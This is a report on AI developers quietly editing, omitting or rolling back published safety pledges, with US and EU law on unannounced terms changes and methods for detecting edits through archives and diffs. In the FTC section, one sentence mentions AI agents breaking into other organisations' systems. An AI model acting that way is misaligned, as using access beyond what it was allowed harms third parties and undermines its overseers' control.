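# Silent removals and unannounced edits of safety pledges on AI developers' websites

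## What a silent edit is, and where safety pledges are published

In early March 2025, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website safety commitments it made in 2023 at the Biden administration's suggestion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

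AI developers publish many safety pledges, which are public statements that they will or will not do something for the sake of safety or responsible use, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Most pledges are on the developer's own website, where the developer can reword or delete them at any time. Later visitors see only the current version of the page.

A silent edit is a change to a published pledge that the developer did not announce or mark at the time. Anthropic's deletion is an example, if The Midas Project's account is right.

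An omitted change is harder to spot because the developer announces a new version and publishes a summary of the changes, but leaves a substantive one out. Anthropic's version-history page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous model capabilities, did not highlight a change to an early promise about "ASL-4", one of the policy's higher tiers of safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article by a freelance journalist, later clarified that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss the change. Omission is therefore a matter of degree, since someone who read only the summary would have missed this change but could have found it by opening the PDF.

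In an announced rollback, the developer weakens a pledge and discloses and explains the change itself. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the same policy, which no longer contained the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described that promise as the company's centrepiece. On these accounts, Anthropic has done all three things.

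The labels describe how a developer communicated a change, not whether the change was good or bad. A silent edit may fix a typo or even strengthen a pledge, and an announced rollback may weaken one substantially.

### The documents, from loosest to firmest

A values or principles page is the easiest place to change a pledge. It is usually a few paragraphs of ordinary web text on what the company believes and what it will refuse to build. Such pages often have no version number, customers don't have to accept them, and the company can rewrite them without anyone's consent.

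Companies use transparency pages to report how they are carrying out promises they made elsewhere. Anthropic's transparency hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, covers subjects from cybersecurity to child safety and lists the related voluntary commitments under most headings. It has one "last updated" date near the top and offers archived copies by half-year, but readers have to compare the copies themselves to see what changed.

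In the archived copy of the hub from 28 August 2025, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would evolve "while maintaining this fundamental commitment to safety". The July 2026 copy still has those words, although Anthropic dropped the pause promise between those dates. The newer copy adds a sentence about the February 2026 update, which Anthropic describes there as reflecting its "current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk", without mentioning the pause. Anthropic had announced the change elsewhere, so it was not silent, but someone who relied on the hub alone would have missed it.

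A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. It can contain a safety pledge because a ban on some use is, in effect, a promise not to provide its models for that use. Customers have a practical reason to read these rules, which gives the developer some reason to tell them about changes. But developers revise these policies routinely, so a weakened rule can easily pass as an ordinary update. Anthropic, for example, says on its hub that it regularly updates its usage policy as it learns how people use its models.

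Safety frameworks are more formal. They set out how a developer will test for and guard against severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers tend to issue them as documents with version numbers, which makes changes easier to notice and cite. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy, so a developer that rewrites its framework is not necessarily breaking it.

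Some frameworks now also have legal force, which brings duties to publish changes. Anthropic keeps two documents for this reason. It says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with California's AI safety law SB 53, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, Gallagher criticises this arrangement because the detailed promises are in the voluntary document and the legally binding one is much thinner. Even within one company, a pledge's legal force can depend on which document it is in.

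The mission statement in a US nonprofit's tax return is a less obvious place to look for a safety pledge, but it is the hardest of these texts to alter quietly. Most large tax-exempt organisations file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service each year, and the form has space for a description of the mission. The filed return is a public record. An organisation can change the wording the following year or file an amendment, but it cannot reword a return it has already filed. It does not have to point out that the wording differs from the previous year's. Among the big AI developers, this matters mainly for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

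### The White House commitments of July 2023

Some pledges also exist in a copy that no company controls. The White House commitments are the best-known American example. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the seven original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023).

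The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight numbered promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. On safety, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous, and to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. On trust, they promised to develop ways to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

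Where the promises concern particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in mid-2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text sets no end date and does not tie the promises to the administration that obtained them, so a change of president did not by itself end them. It also does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they covered enough of the same issues.

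The companies agreed to publish a report with each significant new public model release within scope. The report would cover their safety evaluations (including dangerous-capability results, as far as they could responsibly disclose them), the model's important limitations and its effects on societal risks. The companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. But no clause required them to post the commitments on their own websites, keep them there, or tell anyone if they changed their minds. The commitments also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement.

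The White House document does not name the signatories either, so a company's own page can add an acknowledgement, in the company's words, that it made the promises. Deleting the page removes that acknowledgement, even though the government's text remains.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came ten months later, at a summit in Seoul that the UK and South Korea hosted. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen signatories, including all seven of the original White House companies, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai.

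These promises are narrower in subject and more demanding. According to AGORA's unofficial archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation would assess the risks of its most advanced models across their life cycle, define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and say how it meant to keep risks below them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all.

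Publication is central to the Seoul commitments, unlike those of 2023. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. If its approach later changed, it would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This is about as close as either set of voluntary commitments comes to a promise against silent edits, but it sets no deadline or required form for the update and provides no body to handle complaints. It also covers the organisations' approaches to the outcomes agreed at Seoul, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to an edit to a general values page.

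Under a separate clause, signatories should report publicly on how they are implementing the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from that clause to ask what should be public and what only governments should see. Because of the exception, an outsider checking a pledge has to allow that a signatory's silence on a point may be permissible.

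The signatories have only partly kept their promise to publish. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. IBM and Samsung are not on it, although METR's older index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records related documents from both. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was largely placeholders, and by Gallagher's account it published a fuller version six months after its own deadline.

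The signatories at Seoul also affirmed all eight White House items as current best practice, in the same order. Some of the wording is shorter, and the item on societal-risk research no longer mentions bias, discrimination or privacy. A signatory that takes the White House list off its website remains on record for most of the same promises in a document it cannot edit. The official landing page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a dated log of its changes, including an entry for 7 February 2025, when more organisations joined.

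### Three questions to ask of any edit

An edit to a safety pledge raises three separate questions, which are whether the text changed, whether readers were told, and whether the developer's conduct changed. News coverage often conflates them, though they require different evidence. Old copies of a page can show whether its wording changed. Checking whether readers were told means looking for an announcement, a note on the page or an entry in a version history, and confirming that it appeared at the time of the edit and not after a reporter asked about it. A change in conduct is the hardest to establish from outside, because it depends on what the company tested, spent or withheld, most of which is private.

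A confirmed change of text doesn't show whether a company has dropped a pledge or changed its practices. Anthropic removed words about a promise, but Clark said the company would keep it, and by August 2025 the company's transparency hub listed the White House commitments, fourth of eight. Both the assurance and the listing are the company's own statements, and neither is evidence of how Anthropic tested or secured its models in the meantime.

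A company can also fail to keep a pledge without changing its wording. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites unnamed sources who said the team never received it. According to Quartz's summary of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and one source was unsure whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%. If that figure is right, OpenAI fell short on either reading. Comparing old and new web pages could not have revealed this shortfall, which came to light through people who knew the team's budget.

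The dispute is often over what an unchanged sentence requires. xAI's August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to such a model.

OpenAI had a similar argument with The Midas Project in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The watchdog held that this rating triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and the watchdog's reading wrong. OpenAI pointed to the safety report it had released with the model, in which it said the safeguards applied only to high cyber risk "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators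 whom Gallagher cites, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the original language was clear. OpenAI had published its narrower reading in the safety report and not in the framework, so someone checking the framework for edits would not have found it.

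## Silent changes to terms of service, and the backlash and law that followed, 2004 to 2024

Disputes over quietly reworded web pages are older than AI safety pledges. Consumer websites have long had terms of service, which form the company's contract with users, and a privacy policy, which describes what the company does with personal data. A company can edit both on its own. When companies loosened these texts without telling anyone, users could complain that they had signed up, or handed over their data, under the old wording. Courts and regulators developed the law on unannounced changes around that complaint, which few readers of a safety pledge could make.

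### Facebook, Instagram, Google and Zoom

On 4 February 2009, Facebook replaced its terms of use. The old terms gave the company a broad licence to use whatever people posted, but if a user removed something, "the license granted above will automatically expire". Facebook deleted that sentence and added that the licence would continue after a user closed their account. A company lawyer announced the new terms on Facebook's blog the same day, so the edit was not silent, but the lawyer described them as a simplification that merged several documents and did not mention the change to the licence.

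The Consumerist, a consumer-affairs blog, noticed the missing sentence on 15 February, eleven days after the change. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied the next day that users owned their information and that the company would not share it in ways they did not want. His reply described Facebook's conduct but did not address his critics' objection to what the new text allowed. Facebook restored the old terms on the night of 17 February, as the privacy group EPIC was preparing a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The company then drafted replacement terms in public and let users vote on them that April.

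On 17 December 2012 Instagram, which Facebook had bought that year, published new terms a month before they were due to take effect. One clause would have let businesses pay Instagram to show users' names and photos in promotions, without paying the users. Many people thought this would let Instagram sell their photos, and threatened to leave. Kevin Systrom, Instagram's co-founder, denied any such plan, and on 20 December the company restored its earlier wording on advertising. Because Instagram had published the terms in advance, users could object before the clause applied to them.

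On 1 July 2023, Google changed a few words in its privacy policy. It had previously written that it used publicly available information to train its "language models" and build features like Google Translate. It replaced "language models" with "AI models" and added its chatbot Bard and its Cloud AI services to the examples. Gizmodo reported the edit two days later. Anyone could confirm it, because Google keeps dated earlier versions of the policy online with the changes marked. A spokesperson said the company was only clarifying that a long-standing practice extended to newer services, and Google kept the new wording.

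That sentence covered anything on the open web, including writing by people who had never used a Google product. An email to account holders would not have reached those people. Of these cases, this one is most like a safety pledge in that both concern many people who have no dealings with the company.

Zoom's change took the longest to surface. In March 2023 the video-calling company revised its terms to give itself a licence to use customers' content for purposes that included "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing". The technology site Stack Diary drew attention to the clause on 6 August, more than four months later. The next day Zoom added a sentence saying it would not train AI on audio, video or chat content without consent. Critics pointed out that a meeting's host could consent on everyone's behalf, so a participant who disagreed could only leave the call. On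 11 August Zoom removed the exception for consent and stated in its terms that it did not use such content to train AI models. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, blamed an internal process failure.

Like Zuckerberg, Zoom gave an assurance about its conduct, but it put the assurance in its terms, where customers could hold the company to it, as well as in a blog post.

### What US law requires of a company that changes its text

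Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC first applied Section 5 to a changed privacy policy in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products.

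Gateway's policy said that it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and that it never passed on identifying information about children under 13. Gateway had also promised to announce material changes on its site or by email and to let customers opt out. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), alleged that Gateway began renting out customers' details in April 2003, including their purchase histories and the age ranges and genders of their children. Gateway did not post a revised policy allowing this until 20 June.

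Gateway was found out when a Washington Post reporter saw its customer list advertised in a trade magazine for marketers, according to an account on the library news site LISNews. Marketers could rent the list for $95 per 1,000 names. Gateway suspended the rentals on 1 July 2003, having earned about $4,608 from them.

The FTC brought three charges against Gateway. It alleged that the company's promises about renting data and about children were false and therefore deceptive, that applying the new policy to information customers had supplied under the old one was unfair, and that breaking its promise to notify customers of changes was also deceptive. Gateway had posted the new policy on its site, but the FTC did not accept this as notice because the company had given no indication that the policy had materially changed or where the changes were.

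In an explanation published with the settlement, the FTC (2004) stressed that Gateway's new practice directly contradicted the promise under which the company had collected the information. The injury the FTC described, which included unwanted direct mail, was fairly mild. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, then the agency's head of consumer protection, in its press release.

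The FTC's final order required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before applying a material change in its privacy policy to data it already held. Gateway admitted no violation, and the order was due to end in September 2024. Such a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and it is good evidence of how the FTC reads the statute but much weaker evidence of how a judge would.

A court did rule on unannounced changes to online terms three years later, in a contract case. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, and Talk America then took over the business. It posted a revised contract on its website that added charges, a class action waiver, an arbitration clause and a clause choosing New York law. Douglas said nobody told him about the changes. The company charged his credit card automatically, so he had no reason to visit the site, and he kept using the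 service for four years. When he sued over the charges, Talk America relied on the new terms to force him into arbitration.

In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit sided with Douglas, reasoning that a revised contract is only an offer and that nobody can accept an offer they don't know about. Continued use of a service can count as acceptance, if at all, only after the customer has had proper notice. The court added that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. Douglas would have had to check every day and "compare every word" of the posted contract with his own, a comparison that software now does. This was the first time a federal appeals court had considered whether posting a revised contract was enough by itself to bind customers.

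The law firm Fenwick (2007) pointed out that neither court had seen Douglas's original contract. The ruling might have been different if that contract had a clause accepting website posting as sufficient notice. Talk America could not hold Douglas to the new terms, but the court did not penalise it for posting them.

The genetic-testing company 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, had a clause in its old privacy policy that reserved the right to change the text at any time. The company promised to notify customers by posting the new version or through its services, and it treated continued use of the services as agreement. In April and December 2020, it posted revised policies that let it share customers' information, including genetic data, with more kinds of third parties, such as supermarket chains and makers of nutritional supplements. Despite the clause, the FTC charged in *In the Matter of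 1Health.io Inc* that the change was unfair because the company had applied it to existing customers without taking any step beyond posting the new policies.

The case is unusual because 1Health had not yet shared anything under the new wording. The FTC acknowledged this, but objected that the company "could do so at any time without further notice to consumers". In Gateway's case, the agency could cite a change in conduct as well as in text, but it based the unfairness charge against 1Health on the unannounced edit alone. The FTC also argued that the prominent privacy promises in 1Health's advertising showed the company knew customers cared about privacy.

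In June 2023, the FTC proposed a settlement that required 1Health to pay $75,000 and to get consent before sharing health data with third parties, whether customers had supplied the data before or after the 2020 changes. The FTC later made the order final.

Lawyers doubted the theory that an edit can be unlawful before anyone acts on it. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with 1Health.io Genetic Testing Firm* (2023) pointed out that the agency had listed injuries that disclosure might cause without explaining how the edit itself had caused or was likely to cause any. A month earlier, a judge had dismissed an FTC complaint against the data broker Kochava for a similar gap, although the court let an amended version go ahead in 2024. 1Health settled, so no judge ruled on the point in its case. The company also had other reasons to settle, because the FTC had accused it of leaving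 more than 2,600 people's health and genetic information exposed online. The case is therefore weak support for the theory.

### The FTC's warning to AI companies, and its status now

FTC staff applied both privacy cases to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), published on 13 February 2024 according to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). They argued that AI companies have a conflict of interest, because they want user data to train models and have already promised to protect it, and that some might resolve it by quietly rewriting the promise. They wrote that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to start sharing data or training AI on it and to tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy.

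VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late, citing Google's edit of the previous July. The warning is also narrower than its title, which mentions only quietly changing terms. The FTC staff wrote about promises on user data, and in both cases they cited, the company already held the data when it changed the text. They did not discuss promises about how a company tests or releases its models.

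The post was still on the FTC's website at the end of May 2026, but the agency had taken down other posts about AI. WIRED's *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI* (2025) identified three from the tenure of Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025. Using copies stored by the Internet Archive, WIRED found that one of them, "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", was live on 12 August 2025 and gone by 15 August. The FTC did not respond when WIRED asked about the removals.

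The 2024 warning never had legal force of its own, because it was a staff blog post describing how the FTC might apply Section 5. That statute remains in effect whatever happens to the post, but the agency's willingness to bring such cases can change. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that it had accused of helping people write fake reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency now considered it wrong to condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The 1Health charge also depended on something a company could do but had not yet done, so the FTC might be reluctant to bring it today.

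In autumn 2026, however, the FTC opened an investigation into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had broken the laws on unfair and deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The inquiry followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC had demanded documents on safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The agency could use this material to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. By early November it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives but had announced no action against OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*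 (2026).

### Notice duties in the European Union

American law mostly deals with quiet changes after the event. The European Union has two rules that require notice directly.

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires providers of intermediary services, which include internet access, web hosting and social networks, to inform users of any significant change to their terms and conditions. The Act defines terms and conditions as all clauses that govern the contract between provider and user, whatever the provider calls the document. The duty therefore still covers a rule that a platform moves from its terms to a page of "community guidelines", provided that the rule is still part of the contract. The Act sets no minimum notice period for these changes and does not define "significant".

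The Platform-to-Business Regulation is more exact but covers fewer people. Since July 2020 it has protected businesses that sell to consumers through an online marketplace, app store or similar service. The platform must notify them of a proposed change to its terms on a "durable medium", such as email, and must normally wait at least 15 days before applying it. The wait must be longer if the businesses need more time to adapt, and they may end the contract before the wait is over. Any change that breaks these rules is void. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

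If Facebook had made its 2009 change in the EU under today's rules, it would probably have had to tell users about the deleted sentence, because a licence that never expires is hard to call insignificant. But both duties apply to contract terms. A developer's values page is not part of anyone's contract, and its safety framework usually is not either. Many AI developers also sell access to a model directly, and it is not clear that this makes them intermediaries.

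### How far this law reaches a safety pledge

Suppose a developer states on its website that, before releasing any major model, it will have outside experts test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The promise protects the public, but hardly any of its members gave the developer anything in return, so contract law gives them no claim if the developer abandons the promise. *Douglas* does not help them either, because it lets customers refuse new terms they never accepted, and members of the public have no terms to refuse. The Gateway and 1Health cases concerned old customer data, which has no equivalent here because the promise is about models the developer has yet to release.

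Usage policies look more promising because customers do agree to them, but a contract protects the parties to it, and a ban on a harmful use mostly protects people other than the customers. If a developer quietly deletes a ban on military uses, its customers gain freedom and have little reason to object. A developer that quietly tightens its usage policy takes the greater legal risk, since a customer could argue that the new restriction doesn't apply.

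The remaining option is a deception claim, which doesn't require a contract. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, the agency would have to show that the developer made a claim or left out information, that the claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The agency would not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive, or that any particular person relied on the claim.

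The claim has to be specific enough to be false. 1Health advertised "Rock-solid Security", but the FTC's complaint based its charge on the claim beneath that slogan, that 1Health exceeded industry-standard security practices, because an investigator could check it. By the same reasoning, "we are committed to safety" is probably too vague, while a promise to have outsiders test every major model is specific enough.

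Most claims over a silent edit would fail because it would be hard to show that the developer's website was false. If the developer skips the tests while the promise is still on its site, the promise is misleading in the same way as Gateway's promise not to rent out data. If it deletes the promise before skipping the tests, falsity is much harder to show. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. If reports about the team's actual share are right, that promise fits a deception claim better than most deleted pledges do, although it involved no edit. The law thus gives a company that plans to stop keeping a promise a reason to delete it first, but much less reason to tell anyone.

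Silence itself could be deceptive if a company had promised to announce changes. Gateway had promised to tell customers about changes, and the FTC treated its failure to do so as a separate violation. Signatories of the Seoul commitments made a comparable promise to explain changes in their approach "through public updates". A regulator could argue that a signatory which rewrites its safety framework without saying so has broken that promise, whatever it does with its models. But this is an extrapolation from a settlement over a mailing list, and the regulator would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

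Materiality is easier to argue when the developer uses the pledge to sell its product. The FTC presumes that express claims about a product are material, and a company that advertises its chatbot as the safe choice can hardly argue that safety doesn't matter to buyers. A commitment made to a government and posted on a policy page is less closely connected to a purchase, though the distinction is not sharp. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of which it had sent to newspapers and universities, could count as commercial speech under the state's false-advertising law. Nike later settled, so the courts never decided whether the statements were false. Those statements also described existing conditions, whereas a safety pledge is mostly about what the company will do.

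EU consumer law comes closer to addressing the problem. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has agreed to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, the company must tell consumers that it is bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to change a consumer's decision. It is unclear whether the White House or Seoul commitments qualify as such a code. Here too, a company helps its legal position by deleting the page on which it says it is bound.

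The law also limits who can sue. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. They can sue under California's unfair-competition law, but only if they have lost money or property, and someone who is only less safe than before has lost neither. Investors may be better placed, because US securities law allows claims over misleading statements to shareholders. Infobae reported that Anthropic has filed to list its shares.

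State attorneys general face fewer of these obstacles, and eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. The states allege that the company misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing while weakening safeguards for revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. They seek civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and Arizona also argues that OpenAI has moved away from its original public-interest mission, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, and the allegations remain unproven. The suits have two advantages over a claim about a deleted sentence on testing for biological weapons. The product has millions of identifiable users, and the states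 can describe the harms, such as bad medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

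## How outsiders detect and prove an edit

Anyone who wants to show that a developer dropped a pledge first has to prove that the pledge was there. The developer has the best record of its own website but rarely has to share it outside a lawsuit. Watchdogs, reporters and volunteers therefore keep their own copies.

### Watching a page

A monitor starts by choosing which pages to watch, because the old text is usually lost if nobody copied a page before it changed. It could begin with METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety frameworks, which names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. It would then add each company's values page, usage policy and transparency pages.

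Outsiders also need to monitor PDFs, because a company can replace a file without changing its address. After OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it revised the PDF of the model's system card, a report on how it had tested the model. In one addition, OpenAI acknowledged that the red-teaming had been done on a different version of o1 from the one the public received.

Software then downloads each page on a schedule and saves exactly what the server sent. That file contains menus, cookie notices, scripts and footer links as well as the pledge, so the monitor specifies which part of the page holds the main text. The software removes the rest and compares what remains with the previous copy.

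Attempts to strip menus and footers from a page before comparing versions often fail. ConductAtlas' *ElevenLabs Safety Policy* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of policy changes, records one modified sentence in the safety policy of ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software. The company had only removed links to two developer accounts, on X and YouTube, from a menu or footer. ConductAtlas graded the change as low in severity and neutral for users, which seems right, but someone who only counted entries would count it as an altered safety policy.

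Filters can discard some of this noise, such as new copyright years or changes in spacing. But a filter that discards every small change would also discard the replacement of "will" with "may", which can weaken a pledge. A person has to read the remaining changes and work out what they mean. Open Terms Archive, a public project that records changes to online terms, publishes these interpretations as one-line memos. In a December 2023 memo, it reported that OpenAI had delayed the start date of its new terms for users outside Europe.

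The monitor also has to search for any announcement, including in emails to users and social media posts. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) did this for fourteen changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from the second half of 2025. It recorded how far ahead each platform gave notice, through which channel, and whether users could refuse the change.

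Seven of the fourteen changes came with no advance notice. In October 2025, for example, YouTube removed colloidal silver, a liquid some people sell as a remedy, from its list of harmful substances. The study's only source for that change is Open Terms Archive's own record. The researchers picked their examples to illustrate different kinds of disclosure, so the share is not an estimate of how often platforms give no notice. They also got at least one notice period wrong, classing a YouTube change as having thirty days' notice or more when YouTube announced it on 29 July and applied it on 13 August.

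A careful monitor preserves the evidence before contacting the company, because the company may restore or rewrite the text once a reporter gets in touch. The monitor saves the current page in at least two independent archives and keeps the raw files. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string computed from the file's contents. Any later change to a file would give it a different hash.

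The monitor then asks the company whether, when and why it made the change, and whether it still stands by the old promise. The company may point to an announcement that the monitor missed.

### How a diff works

Most comparison programs look for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come between them. They mark the remaining lines in the old version as deleted and the remaining lines in the new version as added.

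Take an invented pledge page with five lines:

| Line | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We build AI for everyone. | We build AI for everyone. |
| 2 | We test every major model before release. | We test major models before release. |
| 3 | Outside experts take part in the tests. | We publish the results. |
| 4 | We publish the results. | We review this page every year. |
| 5 | We review this page every year. | Sign up for our newsletter. |

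Comparing the lines by position would suggest that four of the five had changed. A diff avoids this mistake by building up the answer from shorter pieces of the two texts. Let $L(i,j)$ be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first $i$ old lines and the first $j$ new lines. It is zero if $i$ or $j$ is zero. If old line $i$ is identical to new line $j$, then $L(i,j) = L(i-1,j-1) + 1$. If the lines differ, $L(i,j)$ is the larger of $L(i-1,j)$ and $L(i,j-1)$. The invented page gives these values:

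| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Old 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom-right value is 3, so the versions share three lines. By tracing back through the table, the program identifies them as old lines 1, 4 and 5. That leaves 5 − 3 = 2 deleted lines and 5 − 3 = 2 added ones:

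```
  We build AI for everyone.
- We test every major model before release.
- Outside experts take part in the tests.
+ We test major models before release.
  We publish the results.
  We review this page every year.
+ Sign up for our newsletter.
```

Programs for long documents apply the same principle with faster methods. Many then compare similar lines word by word. In the testing line, five words stay ("We test major before release"), "every" and "model" disappear, and "models" is new. The loss of "every" matters most, since the company could now test some major models and not others. The change to the newsletter line involves more words but is unimportant.

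A diff can also miss a change in meaning. The line "We publish the results" is identical in both versions, but in the old one it referred to tests involving outside experts. In the new one it may refer only to the company's own tests.

Moved text causes the opposite problem, because a diff usually marks it as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. When Twitter published a new policy on violent speech in early 2023, Fortune (2023) compared it with an archived copy of the site's rules from October 2021, a year before Elon Musk bought the company. The old rules already included a "zero tolerance policy against violent threats", and the ban on threatening people or wishing them harm had only moved out of a section headed "Abusive behavior". The policy was therefore less new than it looked, which a diff of the new page alone could not have shown.

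### Working out the edit window

Captures rarely show the moment of an edit. They give an edit window, which runs from the last capture with the old text to the first with the new. Suppose an archive has these captures of the invented page:

| Capture (invented dates) | Text |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Old |
| 10 March | Old |
| 24 March | New |
| 2 April | New |

The company edited the page between 10 and 24 March, a window of 14 days. If the archive had missed the 24 March capture, the first copy with the new text would date from 2 April and the window would be 23 days, even though the edit happened on the same day.

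Suppose the company released a major model on 17 March. Critics might say that it deleted the promise of outside testing to clear the way for the release, but the captures can't show which came first. If a second archive had a copy of the old text from 18 March, the window would shrink to six days and the edit would have to have come after the release. The narrowest window runs from the latest copy of the old text to the earliest copy of the new text, drawn from any reliable source.

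This method assumes a single edit. If a company changed the page twice between two captures, the captures would show only the combined result, and if it changed the text and then restored it, they would show no change. A "last updated" date on the page can help, but it is the company's own claim. Time zones matter when the captures are close together, because the Wayback Machine dates them in Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven or eight hours ahead of San Francisco.

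The more often someone checks a page, the more precisely they can date an edit. WIRED could date the removal of an FTC blog post to a three-day period in August 2025 because the Internet Archive happened to have copied the post on 12 August. A program that reliably checks twice a day narrows the time of an edit to about 12 hours.

### The tools

The Wayback Machine is usually the first place to look. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, opened it to the public in 2001, and by October 2025 it held a trillion pages. Its crawlers copy pages automatically, and anyone can ask it to save a particular page. Its "Changes" feature shows two captures side by side and colours the deleted and added text. The archive may copy a company's home page many times a day but an obscure policy page only once every few months.

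Archive.today, which has run since 2012, saves pages only when somebody asks. It can often copy pages that ordinary crawlers can't reach, but its operator is anonymous. In February 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to stop linking to it after concluding that the operator had altered some captures. This is a serious problem for anyone whose only proof of an old pledge is an archive.today capture.

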